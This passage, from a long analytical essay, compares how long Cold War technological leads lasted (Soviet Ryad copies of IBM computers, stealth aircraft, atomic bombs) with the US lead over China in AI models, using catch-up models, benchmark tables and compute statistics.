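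IBM had just solved this problem. Its System/360, announced in 1964, was a range of computers of different sizes that ran the same software, so a customer could move to a bigger one without rewriting its programs. The Soviet government wanted its own range, which it called Ryad ("row"). V. K. Levin, who led the pilot project, explains in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)* how this plan became a decision to copy IBM's range.

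Foreign computer designs attracted the Soviet Union more for their software than their hardware. Levin recalls that nobody in the country was seriously trying to write the kind of operating system the new machines would need. In January 1967 a commission concluded that engineers should copy a foreign design exactly, because only then would foreign programs run on it. Officials argued for almost three more years about whether to copy an American, British or German design. The British and German companies offered licences, but the government did not find the foreign currency in time. Meanwhile, Soviet bookshops were selling translations of IBM's manuals. The government chose IBM's System/360 at the end of 1969, and the CIA, working from outside the country, dated the decision to the same time.

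Copying the System/360 was hard. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977) reports that the Soviet Union secretly obtained some of the machines in the mid to late 1960s, and that East Germany obtained one too. East German engineers took theirs apart and measured the components. They then needed at least 7,000 person-years to build a production prototype, and theirs was the most successful copy. Soviet factories, which designed around their own weaker components, began mass production in late 1972, more than two years behind schedule. By then IBM was selling the successor, System/370. From 1971 to 1975 the Soviet bloc built about 1,700 Ryad computers, 10 to 15 per cent of what planners had expected, with roughly a quarter of the planned memory.

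The CIA judged in 1977 that the Soviet Union was using computer technology roughly ten years behind the West's. The agency's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) broke down the lag by comparing when equivalent civilian products first reached customers.

| Technology | Soviet lag, CIA estimate of 1985 |
|---|---|
| Memory chips | 3 to 5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4 to 6 years |
| Minicomputers | 4 to 6 years |
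| Large general-purpose computers (Ryad) | 7 to 8 years |
| Magnetic disks | about 10 years |
| Supercomputers | at least 9 years |

The Soviet lag in large computers stayed the same over a decade of copying American machines. The first generation of Ryad computers copied the System/360 and the second copied the System/370, and each arrived seven to eight years after the machine it copied. The CIA expected the American lead to grow slightly over the rest of the 1980s.

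The agency that made these estimates had badly misjudged the Soviet bomb, but it had much better evidence this time. Its analysts could read Soviet catalogues, inspect machines at trade fairs and compare Soviet copies with the originals. If anything, delivery dates understated the Soviet lag. When the analysts allowed for quality, cost and the number of machines, their estimate of the lag for large computers grew by about four years.

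The CIA attributed much of the American lead's persistence to the Soviet planned economy. Managers had to meet output quotas, so they neglected quality and avoided risky new products. Design institutes and factories coordinated so badly that engineers sometimes had to redesign a product to suit the plant that would make it. Secrecy kept Soviet researchers ignorant of one another's work, and officials worried that widespread access to computers would weaken the state's control of information.

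Low output was both a cause and a symptom of the Soviet lag in chipmaking. American chipmakers said they had learned much of what they knew about production by making chips in huge numbers, which quickly exposes the steps that ruin them. Companies outside the communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was between a hundredth and a thousandth of that. Making so few chips gave Soviet engineers far fewer chances to learn from mistakes.

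Buying a whole factory did not solve the problem. A Japanese company built a plant in Yerevan, in Soviet Armenia, to make plated-wire memory, which suited military equipment because it withstood radiation. The plant could make 120 million bits a year but made fewer than eight million in its first 18 months. The CIA's source blamed the poor quality of Soviet metals, not the Japanese machines. When the Soviet Union took over the plant in December 1976, the Japanese company was giving up plated-wire memory.

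The Soviet lag in computing hurt some users more than others. The CIA believed that the Soviet Union had enough computers for its most important military projects, as long as those projects needed only a few. Factories, ordinary offices and Soviet allies did not have enough. The Soviet government could concentrate its best people and materials on building one bomb, but it could not use that approach to make enough reliable chips for an entire economy.

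### Stealth

A radar sends out radio waves and listens for the echo. How strong the echo is depends on the aircraft's radar cross-section, which is how large the aircraft appears to the radar. The echo also weakens very steeply with distance, so the range at which a radar can detect an aircraft grows only with the fourth root of the cross-section:

detection range ∝ (radar cross-section)^(1/4).

Halving an aircraft's radar cross-section shortens the range at which radar can detect it by only about a sixth, so until the 1970s most designers concluded that the effort was not worthwhile. To make a real difference, they would have had to shrink the cross-section by a factor of hundreds or thousands. A thousandfold reduction cuts the range by a factor of 5.6, so a radar that normally detects an aircraft at 200 kilometres would not detect it until it was 36 kilometres away.

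In the mid-1970s, engineers at Lockheed found a way to make an aircraft hard to detect by radar. They replaced its curves with flat panels, angled to reflect radar waves away from the receiver, and wrote software to calculate each shape's radar cross-section. Some of the theory came from Pyotr Ufimtsev, a Soviet physicist in Moscow who had published work on how waves scatter from edges. American intelligence had that work translated in 1971.

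The Soviet Union thus understood the physics, and its leaders had good reason to want such an aircraft. Brow argues that it also had the industry to build one, because it scored slightly higher than the United States on his index of national power throughout the 1980s. That part of his argument is weak, because the index measures steel, soldiers and energy, and a country can score well on all of them while its computers are years behind.

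Secrecy mattered more for stealth than it had for the atomic bomb, because the world knew after Hiroshima that a bomb was possible. After Lockheed won the contract for a stealth prototype in April 1976, the US government classified even the existence of the programme. Alan Brown, one of the designers, later said that the point was to keep an adversary from learning "that a problem has been solved". The F-117, the first stealth combat aircraft, entered service in October 1983, but the government did not acknowledge it until November 1988.

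By then the Soviet Union had committed itself to air defence, spending heavily on radars, missiles and interceptors to keep American bombers out. It had few long-range bombing missions of its own that would have needed stealth, but American stealth threatened to make much of its investment useless. Caspar Weinberger, President Reagan's defence secretary, estimated that these defences had cost the equivalent of more than $120 billion by 1987. He was defending his own bomber programmes, so the figure deserves some caution, but air defence was clearly a Soviet priority.

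The Soviet Union collapsed three years after the Americans unveiled the F-117. Russia could not afford a comparable aircraft and did not begin work on one until 2002. China began work on a stealth fighter at about the same time, and its J-20 entered service roughly 15 years later, in 2017. For most of the other two decades of the American lead, no country with the means to build such an aircraft was seriously trying to.

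### The offset strategies and the Gulf War

American planners pursued these technologies to make up for the Soviet Union's larger forces, not only to be first. By 1947 the United States had cut its armed forces by about 85 per cent, while the Soviet Union kept a huge army in Europe. Matching that army soldier for soldier would have meant keeping American society on a war footing. An "offset" strategy uses better technology to compensate for a smaller force.

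In the 1950s the American lead was in nuclear weapons. President Eisenhower cut spending on ground troops and threatened to answer a Soviet attack with massive nuclear retaliation. The United States had lost its nuclear monopoly by then, but it was still far ahead, with 3,127 strategic warheads in 1960 against 354 for the Soviet Union.

The American nuclear advantage outlasted the American monopoly on the bomb, which ended in 1949. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* argues that superior nuclear forces made American threats credible for much of the 1950s, and that this credibility declined in the 1960s as the Soviet arsenal grew. On that view, the United States benefited from its nuclear lead for perhaps a decade after losing its monopoly. Brow holds that the advantage ended in 1949, because after that either side could answer a nuclear attack with one of its own. That date is too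 early, because the Soviet Union then had only a handful of bombs and no reliable means of getting them to American cities, so the two countries were not equally vulnerable.

Once nuclear threats had become less believable, American planners looked for a way to stop Soviet tanks without nuclear weapons. In the 1970s and 1980s they developed what they later called the second offset, which combined guided weapons, stealth aircraft, sensors that could find targets far behind the front, and communications that quickly sent the targets' locations to forces that could hit them. All of these depended on microelectronics, the field in which the Soviet Union was weakest.

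These weapons had their first large test in 1991, against Iraq, which had invaded Kuwait. F-117s flew 2 per cent of the attack missions and hit nearly 40 per cent of the strategic targets, such as command centres. They could strike Baghdad on the first night, before other aircraft had destroyed its air defences. After weeks of bombing, the ground war lasted 100 hours, and the American-led coalition lost very few soldiers.

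The Gulf War showed only partly how a war in Europe would have gone. Many observers thought it settled the question because the Iraqi army was the fourth largest in the world and had modelled itself on the Soviet one, but Iraq had less than a tenth of American national power on Brow's index, no aircraft industry of its own and no nuclear weapons. The war did show that technology could defeat numbers when the other side had no comparable technology. In 2003 the same methods quickly defeated Iraq's regular forces but helped little against the insurgency that followed.

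The Gulf War also ended the secrecy that had protected the American lead. Chinese officers had thought of air power mainly as a way to defend their own territory, but what they saw in 1991 changed their minds. China then developed its own guided weapons and sensors, and built up missiles and air defences to keep American ships and aircraft at a distance, a strategy American analysts call anti-access/area denial. Russia did much the same.

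For this reason Brow dates the end of stealth's universal advantage to 2002, long before any rival had an equivalent aircraft. The year is somewhat arbitrary, since that is when a Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, published its first papers on anti-access strategies. Serbian forces had already shot down an F-117 in 1999, after American planners sent the aircraft along the same routes for days. But Brow is right that a rival can take away much of the value of a lead without matching the technology. In 2014 the US defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, responded to these countermeasures by announcing a third offset, which came to include autonomous weapons and artificial intelligence.

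## Is catch-up in AI really faster than in the Cold War?

Measured in calendar time, catch-up in AI is much faster. The median American lead in the Cold War technologies above was a little over four years, while most estimates from 2026 put China's best AI models four to eight months behind. But these figures compare software releases with bomb tests and aircraft in service, and a technology that changes every few months with some that changed once a decade. Political scientists and military officers have tried to explain why some leads last longer than others, and their work helps in judging the difference.

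### Money and organisation

Adoption-capacity theory, set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (Horowitz, 2010), holds that a country that wants to copy a new way of fighting needs both the money to buy or build the equipment and armed forces that can change how they recruit, train and operate. The more money or organizational change an innovation requires, the more slowly it spreads and the longer the first country to use it keeps an advantage.

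Horowitz, a political scientist, applied the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). Technologies with a commercial use usually spread faster than purely military ones. Stealth had no civilian market, so few countries could justify the cost of copying it. Merchants as well as armies wanted railways, and by the mid-nineteenth century every country in Europe had access to them. AI also has commercial uses, but training a complex model takes a lot of hardware. Horowitz thought that if this became too expensive for most countries, the leaders would keep their advantage for longer.

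He left open which effect would be stronger, and he was writing about "narrow" AI, built for one task. Both effects have appeared with the general-purpose models that followed. Training is so expensive that American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the strongest models. But a trained model is software, so anyone can download an open-weight one without paying for its training. Cost has kept most countries away from the frontier, but not China, which can afford to compete.

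Organisational change, the other half of the theory, can reverse a lead. Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but its navy, the best in the world with battleships, at first valued carrier aircraft mainly as spotters for the battleships' guns. The United States and Japan had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a floating airfield. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed.

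AI could meet the same resistance. Replacing piloted aircraft with swarms of cheap drones would threaten the fighter pilots who dominate the air force. Horowitz cites the military's decision not to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself. Uses of AI that threaten nobody's career are easier to adopt, such as the software for sorting through drone video that the US military was already developing in 2017 under Project Maven.

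It is hard to predict which armed forces will adapt faster. Horowitz tested his theory partly on terrorist groups, using a group's age to measure its flexibility. The military technology specialists Andrea and Mauro Gilli argued in an exchange on the scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF that size is a better measure. The two measures give opposite answers for the United States and China, because China's armed forces are younger than America's but also larger.

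### Know-how that is hard to steal

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2018) explains long leads by arguing that weapons have become so complex that copying them no longer saves much time or money. Before the First World War, Germany could build a battleship comparable to Britain's revolutionary *Dreadnought*. A century later, China struggled to match American stealth fighters despite the help of foreign investment, global trade and cyber-espionage.

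Much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, meaning people learn it through practice and can't fully write it down. *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way to Military Technological Superiority* (Gady, 2019), an interview, explains that stolen designs may be out of date or leave out how to make a material or fit the parts together. The missing knowledge is spread across thousands of people, so poaching one engineer achieves little. Tiny errors, such as an impurity in a turbine blade, can destroy an aircraft. The Gillis point out in *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that even a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter.

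China had been working on fighter engines since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on them in the decade before the interview, yet its most advanced ones were still exploding in ground tests. It has since put Chinese-made engines into its J-20 stealth fighter, though a lack of tacit knowledge delayed the copy by decades.

China would be many years behind if frontier models were as hard to copy as jet engines. It is probably closer than that partly because AI developers can tolerate mistakes, since a chatbot that gets one answer in a thousand wrong is still an excellent product. Developers can also find out quickly whether an idea works by trying it on a small model first, and they need far fewer people than an aircraft industry does.

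The Gillis' argument fits other parts of AI better than it fits models. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), a critical response to their work, finds the argument strongest for high-tech systems that draw on a wide range of industries. The chips that models run on fit that description, but the models do not. AI inside a weapon may fit it too. The Gillis found China lagging in aerospace software, among other fields, so software isn't always easy to copy.

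### What a determined rival can do

By Brow's count, Britain's lead in early-warning radar lasted about nine months, the American lead in the atomic bomb under five years, and the American lead in stealth nearly 20 years. He counts the stealth lead as over once countermeasures appeared, long before China had a stealth aircraft. He examined four possible causes of these differences: the political context, the industrial and scientific base, security (how well the leader kept its secrets), and integration (how well it built the technology into its forces and strategy).

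The radar case shows why Brow cares about integration. In 1940 Germany had the better radar sets, but Britain had connected its radar stations to a central command that sent up fighters only when bombers were approaching. German receivers detected the British signals, but General Wolfgang Martini could not believe they came from radar, because their wavelength was 12 metres and German sets used much shorter waves. Since Germany already had radar, Brow's nine months measure roughly how long the integrated system gave Britain an edge, not how long Germany would have needed to invent the technology.

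Brow concludes that integration and political context matter most. He ranks the industrial base lower because a country must already have one to gain a technological lead, and he thinks secrecy extends a lead only a little. Three cases are too few to rank four causes, and secrecy seems to have prolonged the lead in stealth more than his ranking suggests. The four causes are still a useful checklist for AI.

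Political conditions suggest that a lead in AI will be short. Brow expects advantages to be brief when two great powers watch each other closely, since each has the means and the motive to respond. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* gives an example from the early 1970s, when the United States began to put several independently aimed warheads on one missile. American officials assumed that nobody would match their miniaturisation for a generation, and in 1971 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, called the technology the last frontier of American advantage in strategic nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union caught up in about five years, and its bigger missiles could carry more warheads than the American ones. The paper calls the officials' mistake the "fallacy of the last move", the belief that a rival will have no answer to a new weapon. China is trying at least as hard to catch up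 in AI as the Soviet Union did in missiles.

China also has the industrial and scientific base, apart from the most advanced chips. Unlike the stealth programme, AI companies announce what their models can do and sell access to them, even if they keep the weights and training methods private. Rivals therefore know at once that someone has solved the problem.

A country that builds AI into its armed forces much better than its rival could keep that advantage for years, even while both have similar models. That country won't necessarily be the one with the best model. In 1940, Germany had better radar sets than Britain, but Britain used radar more effectively in its air defences.

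### Plutonium and chips

Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army captain and research scientist, argues in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that nobody can keep AI breakthroughs exclusive for long (Dotterrer, 2026). He attributes this to "idea fluidity", meaning that researchers publish their methods, companies release open models, and people move between countries. He writes that rivals once needed years or decades to replicate a military breakthrough, but in AI they need months or even weeks.

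His main contrast is with the atomic bomb. Physicists everywhere have understood nuclear fission for most of a century, but only nine countries have nuclear weapons. He thinks this is because governments can deny others enriched uranium and precision equipment. In his view, they can't control chips in the same way, because chips are commercial goods that companies sell around the world in growing numbers.

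The contrast between AI and nuclear weapons is weaker than it looks. The Soviet Union tested a bomb about four years after the United States did, despite the American near-monopoly on rich uranium ore. Denying materials has done more to keep smaller countries from building a bomb than to stop a great power, and many of the countries without one could build it but have chosen not to. The number of countries that ever acquired a technology also doesn't show how quickly the second one did. Only two countries regularly produce models near the frontier, which is fewer than have built nuclear weapons.

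Dotterrer's evidence about chips is also mixed. He points out that in December 2025 the White House allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, when 18 of the world's 20 largest AI chip clusters relied mainly on that generation of chip. This is evidence that the US government was willing to allow the sales, not that it was unable to prevent them. He also says that American designers dominate the supply chain for advanced chips, which should make the chips easier to control.

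He is right about a more basic difference. A country can't build a bomb without enough plutonium, but a developer with too few chips can still train a smaller model or train one later. Restricting chips can therefore lengthen a rival's lag, but it is unlikely to create a monopoly, especially since models, unlike bombs, can be downloaded.

"Weeks" is an exaggeration of how fast others catch up, at least at the frontier. Dotterrer's example is LLaMA, a Meta model that leaked in March 2023, after which outside programmers produced many variants within weeks. They started from weights that Meta had already trained, so they were modifying a model, not building one from scratch. His three-month figure for the open-weight lag is also at the low end. Epoch AI later estimated four to six months, depending on what counts as catching up.

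Dotterrer accepts that the ability to adapt a model to a particular military problem spreads less easily, because it takes tacit, local knowledge. He concludes that the United States should try to put new models to use faster than its rivals.

### A release is not a weapon in service

Most of the Cold War bomb and space leads are measured from one side's first test or launch to the other's, which is reasonably comparable to the time between two model releases. The stealth lead is measured from one aircraft's entry into service to another's. China revealed the J-20 in 2011, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Washington Watch* reported that the Pentagon did not expect it to be operational before 2018. It entered service in 2017. Measuring to the 2011 unveiling instead would shorten the American lead by six years.

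Military use of AI faces a similar delay. The US Defense Department has ordered its staff to integrate commercial models within 30 days of release, according to Dotterrer, but certifying a weapon takes far more than installing software. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* describes an experimental program for finding missiles in images. Its developers had trained it on pictures of a single missile seen at an angle. When shown several missiles from almost directly above, it was correct about a quarter of the time, and it reported 90 per cent confidence in its wrong answers.

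The lead that matters to an army is therefore

lead in service = lag between releases + follower's fielding time − leader's fielding time.

Suppose an American model comes out six months before its Chinese equivalent. If American forces need 18 months to put it into service and Chinese forces need 12, both will have it at the same time. If those fielding times are reversed, the American lead is a year. Nobody has published fielding times good enough to make this calculation for real models, so the lag between releases can't show who has the military lead.

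It is harder to tell when a country reaches a new level of AI than when it tests a nuclear weapon. American aircraft detected the first Soviet test by collecting radioactive dust, but a Modern War Institute article on comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons warns that nothing similar would reveal a breakthrough in AI. Analysts mostly have to date models by their release, when developers may already have had them for months.

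### Months in a fast-moving field

AI advances so fast that a few months can make a large difference. Dotterrer reports that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year. At that pace, a developer whose methods are eight months behind needs 3^(8/12), or about 2.1, times as much compute as the leader for the same result. In chips, the fastest-moving technology of the Cold War, the number of transistors doubled roughly every two years. By this rough conversion, an eight-month lag in AI is equivalent to a lag of about 25 months in Cold War chips, still well short of the four to six years by which the CIA thought Soviet microprocessors trailed in 1985.

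Another way to adjust for the pace is to measure the lag in product generations, dividing it by the average time between the leader's successive products. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb 49 months after the United States. In March 1949, 44 months after the first American test, American factories began producing the Mark 4, which replaced the Nagasaki design. The Soviet lag was therefore 49 ÷ 44, or 1.1 generations.

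One example in AI is DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI placed level with GPT-5, then eight months old. OpenAI had released at least three successors in those eight months (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5), or one every 2.7 months, so DeepSeek was three generations behind.

| Follower's product | Lag | Leader's successive products | Average interval | Lag in generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb | 49 months | Nagasaki design, Mark 4 | 44 months | 1.1 |
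| Soviet Ryad computers | 7 to 8 years | IBM System/360, System/370 | 6 years | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| Chinese J-20 | 34 years | F-117, B-2, F-22, F-35 | about 11 years | about 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | 2.7 months | 3 |

By this count, the American lead over DeepSeek was as long, in generations, as the lead in stealth. But the count depends on what qualifies as a generation, and companies choose version numbers partly for marketing. A stricter count would include only major steps. The United States took 88 months to get from its first atomic bomb to its first hydrogen bomb, so the Soviet lag was 0.6 of a generation. OpenAI took 29 months to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5, so DeepSeek's lag was 0.3 of a generation. Measured in generations, the AI lead was nearly three times as long as the atomic lead by the first count, but half as long by the stricter one.

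A follower can match an older product and still be behind the leader. The Soviet test in 1949 ended the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, even though the United States had far more bombs. When DeepSeek matched GPT-5, OpenAI lost only its exclusive hold on that level of ability, which it had already surpassed. The Soviet Ryad computers are a closer parallel to AI, because they matched one IBM range after another without shortening the lag.

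The claim that AI advantages are unusually short-lived is true in calendar time, since eight months is about a sixth of the American lead with the atomic bomb. The claim is much weaker after accounting for the pace of progress, and it may be false when leads are measured in product generations. The right measure depends on the purpose of the lead. Generations are a sensible unit for companies that compete by releasing better models. Armies need to measure leads in calendar time, because if testing a weapon and training people to use it takes two years, an eight-month lead ends before they finish, however many models have come out.

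## How can a lead persist when each advance is copied within months?

Between January 2024 and July 2026, the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 36.5 points among Chinese models and 36.3 points among American models. Chinese developers matched one American model after another in those 30 months but ended about as far behind as they started. The table shows the best model each country had released by the first day of each month listed, using scores Epoch AI collected on 1 September 2026.

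| Date | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | GPT-4, 126.2 | Yi-34B, 117.0 | 9.2 |
| July 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130.0 | Qwen2-72B, 125.3 | 4.7 |
| January 2025 | o1, 142.7 | DeepSeek-V3, 133.1 | 9.6 |
| July 2025 | o3-pro, 147.5 | DeepSeek-R1 (May version), 142.0 | 5.5 |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 155.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2, 146.5 | 8.6 |
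| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | Qwen3.7-Max, 153.6 | 8.9 |

A leader can stay ahead even if each advance is soon copied, as long as it keeps making new ones. If a follower reaches every level of ability six months after the leader, then by the time it has matched one advance, the leader has made another six months of advances. IBM similarly stayed seven to eight years ahead of Soviet factories while they copied two of its computer ranges in turn.

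It is less obvious why a follower would stay about six months behind instead of catching up or dropping out. One explanation comes from the economist Gan's simplest model.

### Why the gap settles

The follower gains *a* points a month from its own research and *δG* from diffusion, which closes a share *δ* of the gap *G*. If the leader gains *v* points a month, the gap changes each month by

*v* − *a* − *δG*.

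When the gap is small, the follower has little to copy and the leader pulls away. When the gap is large, the follower has a lot to copy and gains ground. In between is a gap at which both move at the same speed. Setting the change to zero gives

steady gap = (*v* − *a*)/*δ*.

The leader covers *v* points a month, so dividing the steady gap by *v* shows how long ago it was where the follower is now:

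steady lag = (1 − *a*/*v*)/*δ*.

When the gap is steady, the follower also moves at speed *v*, so a share *a*/*v* of its progress comes from its own research and the remaining 1 − *a*/*v* comes from diffusion.

The catch-up formula given earlier, ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)/*δ*, comes from the same equation with *v* set to zero. The gap left after *t* months is then (*G* + *a*/*δ*)e^(−*δt*) − *a*/*δ*, and the formula gives the time at which it reaches zero. For a follower that starts from the steady gap, it simplifies to

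catch-up time = ln(*v*/*a*)/*δ*.

A six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time determine both unknowns, *a*/*v* and *δ*. Dividing the second formula by the first removes *δ* and leaves ln(*v*/*a*)/(1 − *a*/*v*) = 2, which holds when *a* is about a fifth of *v*. Diffusion therefore supplies about 80 per cent of the follower's progress, and *δ* is 0.8/6, or about 0.13 a month.

### What would lengthen the lag?

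The first row below is Gan's scenario, in which the leader gains two points a month. The other rows, which are calculated from the formulas above and not reported by Gan, show where the gap would settle if one thing changed permanently.

| Change | Gap in points | Lag in months | Catch-up time in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| Diffusion (*δ*) halves | 24 | 12 | 24 |
| Follower's own research (*a*) doubles | 9 | 4.5 | 7 |
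| Follower's own research falls by a quarter | 12.8 | 6.4 | 14 |
| Leader's speed (*v*) doubles | 27 | 6.8 | 17 |

Chips and researchers mainly affect *a* and *v*, while open weights, copying and published methods mainly affect *δ*. The two groups overlap, since a developer also needs chips to train on what it has copied. Policies that slow diffusion lengthen the steady lag in proportion, but policies that change only *a* or *v* cannot push it beyond 1/*δ*, which is seven and a half months here. A follower with no research of its own would stay exactly that far behind, and would never fully catch up even if the leader halted.

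As a result, the lag is a poor guide to whether export controls are working. If the controls cut China's own research by a quarter, the lag would grow by less than half a month, which is too little to detect when measurement error can shift an estimate by a month or two. But if the leader stopped advancing, China would need two months longer to catch up than it would without the controls.

Slowing diffusion also widens the gap only gradually. If *δ* halved tomorrow, the gap would still be 12 points, and it would take about ten months to get halfway to 24. Gan calculates that if the leader halts before the gap has had time to widen, a 10 per cent cut in diffusion and a 10 per cent cut in the follower's own research each add about 0.6 months to the catch-up time. In the fuller version of the model, where compute keeps growing, halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up from 12 months to 14.9,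 and cutting the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. A government that expects to need its lead soon therefore gains much less from stopping leaks than the table suggests.

A follower cannot take the lead by copying alone, however fast it copies, because there is less to copy as the gap closes and nothing once it has closed. It overtakes the leader only if *a* exceeds *v*, meaning that its own research advances faster than the leader does. In a scenario by the AI Futures Project, China steals American methods and finished model weights but remains three to six months behind through 2028 because it has too little compute.

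A leader that merely slows down may stay in front, but its margin shrinks. If the leader in the first row gained one point a month instead of two, the gap would shrink towards 4.5 points and the catch-up time towards seven months. The lag would fall only from six months to four and a half, so anyone judging by the lag would underestimate the loss.

### Nobody has measured diffusion

The formulas are sound, but both inputs are guesses. They come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for slowing American AI development that the group put together in about a week. The group gives no calculation for the 12-month catch-up time. It argues that catching up would take longer than the lag because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered.

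Gan's 80 per cent therefore puts a number on the forecasters' belief but adds no evidence for it. The forecasters guessed a long catch-up time because they believed that China depends heavily on diffusion, and Gan then inferred heavy dependence on diffusion from their guess.

Gan's fuller calibration also implies that the follower's own research achieves only what the leader could achieve with 1.7 per cent of its compute. That seems very low for a country whose developers built DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3, so 12 months may be too long.

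Measuring the lag more accurately would not settle the question, because very different followers can have the same lag. If China's own research supplied 70 per cent of its progress instead of 20, and *δ* were 0.05, the steady lag would again be six months. But China would then catch a halted leader in about seven months instead of 12, and stopping all diffusion would slow it much less. To distinguish these cases, analysts would have to see how China progresses when the leader stalls or suddenly speeds up.

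### Do the equations fit the record?

American progress nearly stalled once, after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. For a year, no American company released a model that scored even half a point higher on Epoch's index. The best Chinese score rose by 3.9 points a month between July and late September 2023, by 3.5 a month until early November, and then by only 1.2 a month until May 2024, when DeepSeek-V2 came within two points of GPT-4. A follower that relies on diffusion would be expected to slow down this way.

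There are other possible explanations. The first Chinese models on the index were small, which probably understated what Chinese developers could do and so exaggerated their early speed. American progress had also slowed, so further gains may have been hard for everyone. Chinese developers also took only six months to get from Yi-34B's score to DeepSeek-V2's, while Gan's numbers, rescaled to Epoch's index, imply nearly nine for a follower.

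The leader has also sped up once. According to Epoch AI, the frontier rose by 6 points a year with non-reasoning models and has risen by 14 a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024. If *a* and *δ* had stayed at the values that now give a six-month lag, the gap should have grown from 2 points to 7 and the lag from four months to six. In the table at the start of this section, the gap was 4.7 points in July 2024 and averaged 8.2 on the four later dates, a smaller increase than the equations imply. Single releases can change the gap by more than this increase. DeepSeek-R1 cut it from 9.6 points to 3 on one day in January 2025.

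Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) looked for catch-up more directly in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*. They used ratings from LM Arena, a leaderboard where people choose between models' answers and models are rated separately in categories such as coding and creative writing. For 12 developers, they compared how far each trailed its best rival in a category before a release with how much it improved at that release. Each additional ten points behind was associated with 4.8 points more improvement.

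This result is consistent with diffusion, but a developer working on its worst category could produce it without copying anyone. Developers improved most in the categories where they themselves were weak, not simply where a rival was unusually strong. In Gan's equations, a large gap has the same effect whether the follower is weak or the leader is strong. However, the main regression could hardly have detected an effect of the leader's strength, because it compares developers in the same category and quarter, when nearly all of them face the same leader.

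Raman and colleagues also found that the gap between the top model and the tenth-ranked one on LM Arena shrank by 53 per cent between July 2024 and September 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the distance between the best American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". Epoch's index shows no such narrowing. This may be because people find it harder to tell strong models apart, which would make the leader's progress look slower on a leaderboard built from their preferences. In Gan's equations the gap closes as *v* falls towards *a*, so a slowdown in measured progress at the top would be enough to make the follower appear to catch up.

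The Stanford report also found that models from the two countries "have traded the lead multiple times since early 2025", according to Business Today (2026). That contradicts Epoch's record, in which every frontier model since 2023 has been American. The lead also could not change hands in Gan's model while *a* is below *v*, because both sides move smoothly along a single line. But real developers improve in jumps, and a follower may find a better route.

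A leap of this kind would not necessarily end the American lead. Suppose the follower is 12 points behind and a new method moves it forward 15 points overnight, putting it three points ahead. If its own research then advances at 0.4 points a month against the leader's two, the old leader regains the lead in less than two months, even if it learns nothing from the new method. The follower would stay ahead only if the new method also sped up its research enough to raise *a* above *v* permanently. AI that does AI research might give either country a lasting advantage in research speed, because *a* and *v* would then depend on how good each side's models already were.

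## Does the American advantage in chips and data centres secure the lead?

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. This advantage makes it easier for American companies to stay ahead, but Chinese developers have matched their models within months.

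### Who has the compute?

The American share of AI computing power is growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, puts it at 78 per cent for the first half of 2026. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only 10 per cent of the computing power, because many of its chips are weak.

Analysts count compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (first sold in 2022) that would supply the same computing power. Stanford HAI (2026) put the world total at 17.1 million. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, which probably add about another 4 per cent.

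Epoch AI found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The gap between the largest American and Chinese data centres is even wider than the gap between the national totals. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and cost $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The site has 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

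Epoch AI estimated that spending on AI infrastructure was approaching $1 trillion a year by May 2026. China plans to invest $532 billion over five years, or a little over $100 billion a year, and aims to reach 9,800 exaflops of computing capacity by 2030 (Hart 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. If the target refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals the capacity of about ten million H100 chips, less than the world already had when Stanford counted it. Chinese developers also earn less money to spend on chips. The six leading Chinese AI companies have about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

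### Nvidia and Huawei

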